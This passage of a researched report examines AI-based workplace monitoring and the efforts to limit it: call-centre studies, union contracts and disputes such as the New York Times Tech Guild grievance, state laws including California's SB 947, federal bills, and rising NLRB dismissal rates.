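Much of the effect on workers seems to depend on what managers do with the data. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes customer-service agents in India whose software gave them live advice, such as to speak more quietly or slow down. Some employers treated the advice as coaching that agents could ignore when it was wrong. Others used it in performance evaluations, often without considering the context of the call. Both groups of agents had seen the software make mistakes, but those who could use their own judgment felt more in control of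 the service they gave.

In *Making call center jobs better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) found a similar pattern among 2,100 US call-centre workers surveyed in 2017. About 70% said their employer used monitoring data mainly for discipline, while around 30% agreed that it helped them develop their skills. Stress was higher where monitoring was intensive and discipline frequent. In the two least stressful companies, about a third of workers reported very high stress, compared with over 60% at most of the others. The researchers wrote the report for the workers' union, and the responses covered only about 5% of the workforce. The least stressful company also offered better training and had fewer workers who feared layoffs, so gentler monitoring can't fully explain its lower stress.

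In the national survey, 57% of monitored workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. Hertel-Fernandez found no such link for monitoring meant to protect safety or improve performance. The survey recorded workers' opinions of their employers' motives, and workers with harsh bosses may be more likely to assume that monitoring is used for discipline. Interviews by Dencik and colleagues are consistent with the survey results, though. The call-centre workers they interviewed disliked the monitoring but tended to blame the company's culture, its business model and their managers more than the technology.

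An employer can easily move from one use to the other because the recording is the same. In 2021, Genesys advised customers on its website to keep every recorded interaction for legal purposes. The next sentence was "This makes it easy to monitor agent productivity." Christl found that this sentence had since disappeared from the site.

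## What have workers, unions and lawmakers done to limit monitoring?

In the AFL-CIO poll that Sainato covered in May 2026, 7% of people with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, and 70% said it had not. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* also reports that 94% thought workers should know.

The 70% figure doesn't show how many people employers secretly monitor with AI, because workers whose employers use no AI monitoring, and so have nothing to disclose, could truthfully give the same answer. The federation describes a "10-to-1 gap" between what workers expect and what employers tell them, but that ratio seems to compare people who said their employer hadn't disclosed anything with those who said it had.

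David Binder Research conducted the poll in mid-April. According to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, it surveyed 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample as 1,588, but the smaller number fits the reported margin better, since a simple random sample of 1,588 would have a margin of about 2.5 points. The margin for the disclosure question is wider because only people with jobs could answer it.

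The AFL-CIO commissioned the poll to test its own agenda, the "Workers First Initiative on AI", which it had launched as a guide for employers and legislators. Nearly everyone agreed with some of the proposals. For example, 95% wanted a human to make the final decision on anything affecting an individual worker's employment. Fewer might have agreed if the question had mentioned a drawback, such as slower decisions or higher prices. Trust in unions was lower than the release's headline suggests. People's World reports that 38% of voters, less than a majority, rated unions positively on AI and jobs, compared with 17% for the Democrats, 10% for the Republicans and 6% for employers.

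The mildest rule a union or legislature can seek is one requiring employers to tell workers about monitoring. Stricter rules limit what employers do with the data, require a person to check the software's conclusions, or bar employers from collecting some data.

### Union contracts

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which represents many call-centre workers, has bargained over monitoring for longer than most unions. Besides the limits on discipline described earlier, it has won a requirement that managers tell workers when their calls are being recorded, according to Privacy International. Ameenah Salaam of the CWA told senators in a written statement that the union's call-centre contracts limit monitoring tools and restrict the use of digital metrics for discipline and dismissal. Call-centre research links stress most clearly to this disciplinary use of monitoring.

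Such terms can take years to win, and the employer can try to remove them in the next contract negotiation. CWA's *AT&T "Legacy T" Bargaining Report #28* recounts a heated argument over AT&T's proposal to eliminate or change several side letters, including the one on monitoring. The union's negotiators told the company that members had lived in constant fear of secret monitoring before they won that language. The union wrote this account for its own members, so it probably presents the company's position unsympathetically.

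Even a clear limit may have exceptions. CWA's *Electronic Monitoring Stipulation* describes a case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company could discipline employees who failed to follow the process for authenticating customers before discussing their accounts. The union thought the ruling was unclear and negotiated a signed statement confining it to that process. The company's argument was reasonable because an agent who skips the identity check might give a customer's details to a stranger. But without the signed statement, an employer might have used the ruling to justify discipline for many other things it heard on a call.

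Newer contracts deal with AI more directly. According to CWA's *It's Your Contract*, contracts for some union-represented workers at Microsoft require the company to notify the union when AI affects their work. A notice clause gives the union a chance to ask questions and bargain before managers come to rely on the technology, though it doesn't stop the company from introducing it.

A dispute at the New York Times shows how hard it can be to enforce such terms. In May 2026, the NewsGuild of New York filed an unfair labor practice charge and two grievances on behalf of the Tech Guild, its unit of around 700 staff at the newspaper. According to NewsGuild of NY (2026), the Times broke the unit's contract by using AI programs to monitor tech workers' performance and by failing to notify the union. A grievance is a complaint that the employer broke the contract, and it follows a procedure set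 out in the contract that often ends with an arbitrator. The charge, filed with the NLRB, concerned a legal duty to give the union information it needs to bargain or enforce the contract. The union said it had asked about the company's use of AI on 26 March, 22 April and 6 May and received no answer.

Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the Tech Guild's committee on generative AI, said the monitoring gave a "skewed, inaccurate picture" of work that depends on judgment. He compared it to setting journalists an arbitrary quota of stories. People made much the same objection to counting social workers' keystrokes.

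In Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*, a Times spokesperson said the company disagreed with the grievance's description of its conduct and would respond through the normal contractual process. The spokesperson added that it would answer the information request in due course, as it had done with more than 80 others in recent years. The outcome isn't known, and neither side's public statements include the contract language or the monitoring data that an arbitrator would need.

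Katz (2026) reports in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* that the Times Guild, a separate unit of more than 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff, was still seeking AI protections in September, when members protested outside the newspaper's anniversary gala. Its chair, Jim Luttrell, told Fox News that management agreed with the union on the protections themselves but didn't want to put them in a contract. If that's right, the two sides disagree about enforcement, because a union can take a broken contract term to arbitration, but a company can usually change its own policy when it likes. Management said that it had made a fair offer and that the union hadn't responded to its wage proposals for 225 days.

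Union contracts can't limit monitoring for most US workers, because only about one in ten belongs to a union, and the share is lower in the private sector. For non-union workers, limits have to come from the law or the employer.

### State laws

Some state laws require notice of monitoring, others regulate the quotas that employers enforce with monitoring data, and California's new law regulates discipline and dismissal.

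| Law | Main requirement | Whom it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut notice law (1998) | Written notice of the types of electronic monitoring the employer may use | Public and private employees | State labor commissioner |
| New York notice law (2022) | Written notice at hiring of phone, email and internet monitoring | Private-sector employees | State attorney general |
| California warehouse quota law (2022) | Written description of quotas; no quotas that prevent meal, rest or bathroom breaks | Employees of large warehouse operators | Labor Commissioner |
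| New York warehouse quota law (2023) | Similar to California's | Employees of large warehouse operators | State labor department |
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | Human check on automated discipline and dismissal; written notice afterward | Employees | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

Employers can easily follow the notice laws without telling workers much. An employer in New York can have a new hire sign a notice that it may monitor email and internet use, then never mention the subject again. The worker still wouldn't know what score the employer expects or how it calculates that score.

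The warehouse laws go further because they make employers disclose their quotas. In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it didn't have fixed quotas, the same position it took with the Senate committee. The fine covered 59,017 violations, or about $100 each, so even small penalties can add up when an employer treats thousands of people the same way.

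Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions, including those about employment, lending and housing. As passed, it required companies to tell people when they used AI to help make such a decision about them and to offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, and its current form is unconfirmed.

California's first attempt to regulate automated discipline failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. The bill, which state senator Jerry McNerney wrote and called the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. It would also have required employers to tell workers about these systems in advance, according to HR Dive. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports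 that Newsom shared McNerney's concerns but found the rules overly broad.

McNerney returned in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), it became law on 30 September as chapter 859 of that year's statutes and applies from 1 July 2027. 30 September was also Newsom's deadline to act on the year's bills. McNerney's office described it in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the nation.

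Under SB 947, an employer can't rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data behind the decision. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the June version of the bill required a human reviewer to investigate independently. Under that version, the employer couldn't use the software's output if the reviewer found it misleading or the employer couldn't corroborate it.

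Suppose a van camera reports that a driver braked dangerously, and her employer wants to discipline her mainly because of that report. Under the June text, a reviewer would have to look for other evidence, such as the footage. If the footage showed another car cutting in front of her, the employer couldn't use the report against her. The committee cites a real case in which cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result.

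Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. An earlier version let workers sue over violations, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Late amendments also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed references to "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a gig worker off from an app. The June text had covered independent contractors, so these changes appear to exclude many delivery and ride-hailing drivers. Employees also lost a proposed right to a copy of 12 months of their data and got a right to a description instead. A description is less useful to someone who thinks the software made a mistake, because she can't check the individual entries.

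Employers may still find ways around the human check. Much depends on the word "primarily", since a manager who glances at a ranking before signing a warning can say that the decision was mostly his own. Employers may also dispute what counts as an automated decision system. Elsewhere in California law, the term covers data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation but excludes databases and calculators. If that definition applies, a ranking of the slowest 5% of warehouse workers would probably count, but an employer might argue that a plain list of gaps between scans does not.

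The law may also miss software like Atlas, Amazon's model for predicting union activity. The June version banned employers from predicting a worker's behavior, beliefs or intentions to make employment decisions. Amazon says Atlas scores only whole sites, so it could argue that the ban doesn't apply. The committee's analysis describes a tool of this kind, with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups or locations where workers may organize.

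The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that fired 200 people without the required notice would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, and a court can also order other relief. The law doesn't apply to unionized workers if their contract explicitly waives it and meets certain conditions. In the June text, those conditions included protection from algorithmic management. The exemption lets unions negotiate rules that suit a particular workplace, but a weak union might trade away the law's protection.

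SB 947 also does little about the secrecy that bothered people in the AFL-CIO poll. It requires notice after a disciplinary decision, but SB 7 would have also required an employer to tell everyone else that it uses such a system, and SB 947 doesn't appear to. It doesn't limit how much data an employer collects, either. Marr (2026), in *Punching In*, reported that a separate California bill targeting worker surveillance was still under consideration in June, but its outcome is unconfirmed.

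### The arguments over these laws

A broad coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947. Their best argument is probably Newsom's complaint about SB 7. Employers use automated systems to set schedules, assign tasks and discipline people, so a broad rule could burden a restaurant's scheduling program as much as software that recommends dismissals. David Walton, an employment lawyer, told a House committee in February 2026 that AI had become "mission-critical infrastructure" in American workplaces (Walton, *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*, 2026). If he is right, vague rules could be expensive for many businesses.

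McNerney replies that SB 947 doesn't ban these systems and only keeps a person involved in the most serious decisions. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and its supporters included the California Nurses Association. The committee's analysis supports them partly on grounds of accuracy, citing research that found tools for predicting individuals' behavior often perform much worse than their makers promise.

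McNerney has the better argument on dismissal. Checking the evidence before firing someone adds little work for a careful employer, because it should be doing that already. Newsom's objection is stronger against a requirement to give notice of every automated tool, but SB 947 mostly avoids that problem because its notice rule covers only discipline and dismissal.

Human review may not help much if the reviewer has no time to investigate or is afraid to overrule the software. The warehouse manager who responded to a union survey was already part of the process, but said managers were "forced to act on" automatic reports.

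### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills would apply similar rules nationwide. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would make employers disclose what they collect and ban some kinds of collection, including monitoring that interferes with organizing. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions and require them to test such systems for discrimination. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act would require employers to tell warehouse workers their quotas and ban quotas that interfere with breaks. Members of Congress first introduced these bills in 2023 and 2024, and none has become law.

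The Stop Spying Bosses Act would do the most to limit monitoring itself because it would restrict what data employers can collect. The No Robot Bosses Act, like SB 947, would leave most collection alone. In testimony to the House Committee on Education and Workforce, Steffens gave a reason to go further, saying that AI surveillance makes it harder for workers to find private spaces where they can organize or share concerns about safety and pay. Human review of dismissals wouldn't fix that, since workers may stay quiet long before anyone disciplines them.

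Supporters are still trying to get workers' concerns into federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) presents a letter in which the groups warn that employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination. The AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead the effort.

### Dismissals at the NLRB

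Workers can already complain to the NLRB if monitoring interferes with organizing, as the Missouri workers did, but the agency has become more likely to dismiss charges against employers. The Center for American Progress's *The NLRB Is Throwing Out Charges* (2026) compared 15,834 cases closed in 2024 with 25,110 closed between 1 January 2025 and 29 April 2026. This is probably the analysis of "more than 40,000" cases that Sainato covered in July, since the total is 40,944.

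In the later period, the NLRB dismissed 34.7% of the charges that unions filed against employers, up from 20.5% in 2024. For charges that individual workers filed against employers, the dismissal rate rose from 56.7% to 67.4%. The rate for workers' charges against unions barely changed, at 82%, and the rate for employers' charges against unions rose by 3.5 percentage points to 35.6%.

The Center for American Progress is a liberal advocacy group openly critical of the Trump administration, but it explains its method and uses data from the NLRB. Withdrawn charges are the main difficulty, because the NLRB usually invites people to withdraw charges it thinks are weak before dismissing them, and the data don't show why people withdrew. The group therefore leaves withdrawals out of its main figures. It found a similar pattern when it included them, so the increase is unlikely to be just a change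 in how the agency records cases.

The cause is harder to establish. In December 2025, the agency changed its procedures so that whoever files a charge must send supporting evidence within two weeks. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the agency may otherwise dismiss the charge for lack of cooperation. Union lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Glitches in New NLRB Docketing System Lead to Case Dismissals* (2026) said regional offices had thrown out charges over technicalities or the agency's own mistakes, though lawyers got some reinstated. But the new procedure can't explain the whole increase, because it began almost a year into the period studied.

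The agency also has a backlog of more than 17,000 open investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says* (2026), which cites remarks to labor lawyers by William Cowen, who oversees the regional offices. The Center for American Progress blames staff losses for slowing investigations, noting that the field offices hired eight people in 2025 while more than 150 left. LRI Consulting Services, a labor-relations consultancy with a stake in the debate, instead blames the enforcement push under Jennifer Abruzzo, the previous administration's general counsel, in *What Caused The NLRB's Inherited Backlog And A Tripling Of ULP Cases* (2026). Both could be partly right, since an agency that takes on more ambitious cases with fewer people will fall behind.

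Changes in legal policy probably matter too. Ryan Funk, an employment lawyer quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Ryan Funk Speaks With Law360 About NLRB Dismissals Surge* (2026), pointed to the withdrawal of several of Abruzzo's initiatives to broaden workers' protections. One was the 2022 memo on employer surveillance that the Missouri workers relied on. Cowen withdrew it in February 2025 as acting general counsel. The law didn't change, and workers can still file charges about monitoring, but the agency's prosecutors are no longer committed to the memo's argument.

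The two-week deadline could be especially hard to meet in a monitoring case, because the employer has most of the evidence. A worker can describe a warning or photograph a screen, but she usually can't get the software's settings or her coworkers' scores. The Tech Guild said it had spent nearly two months asking the Times for information about its use of AI.
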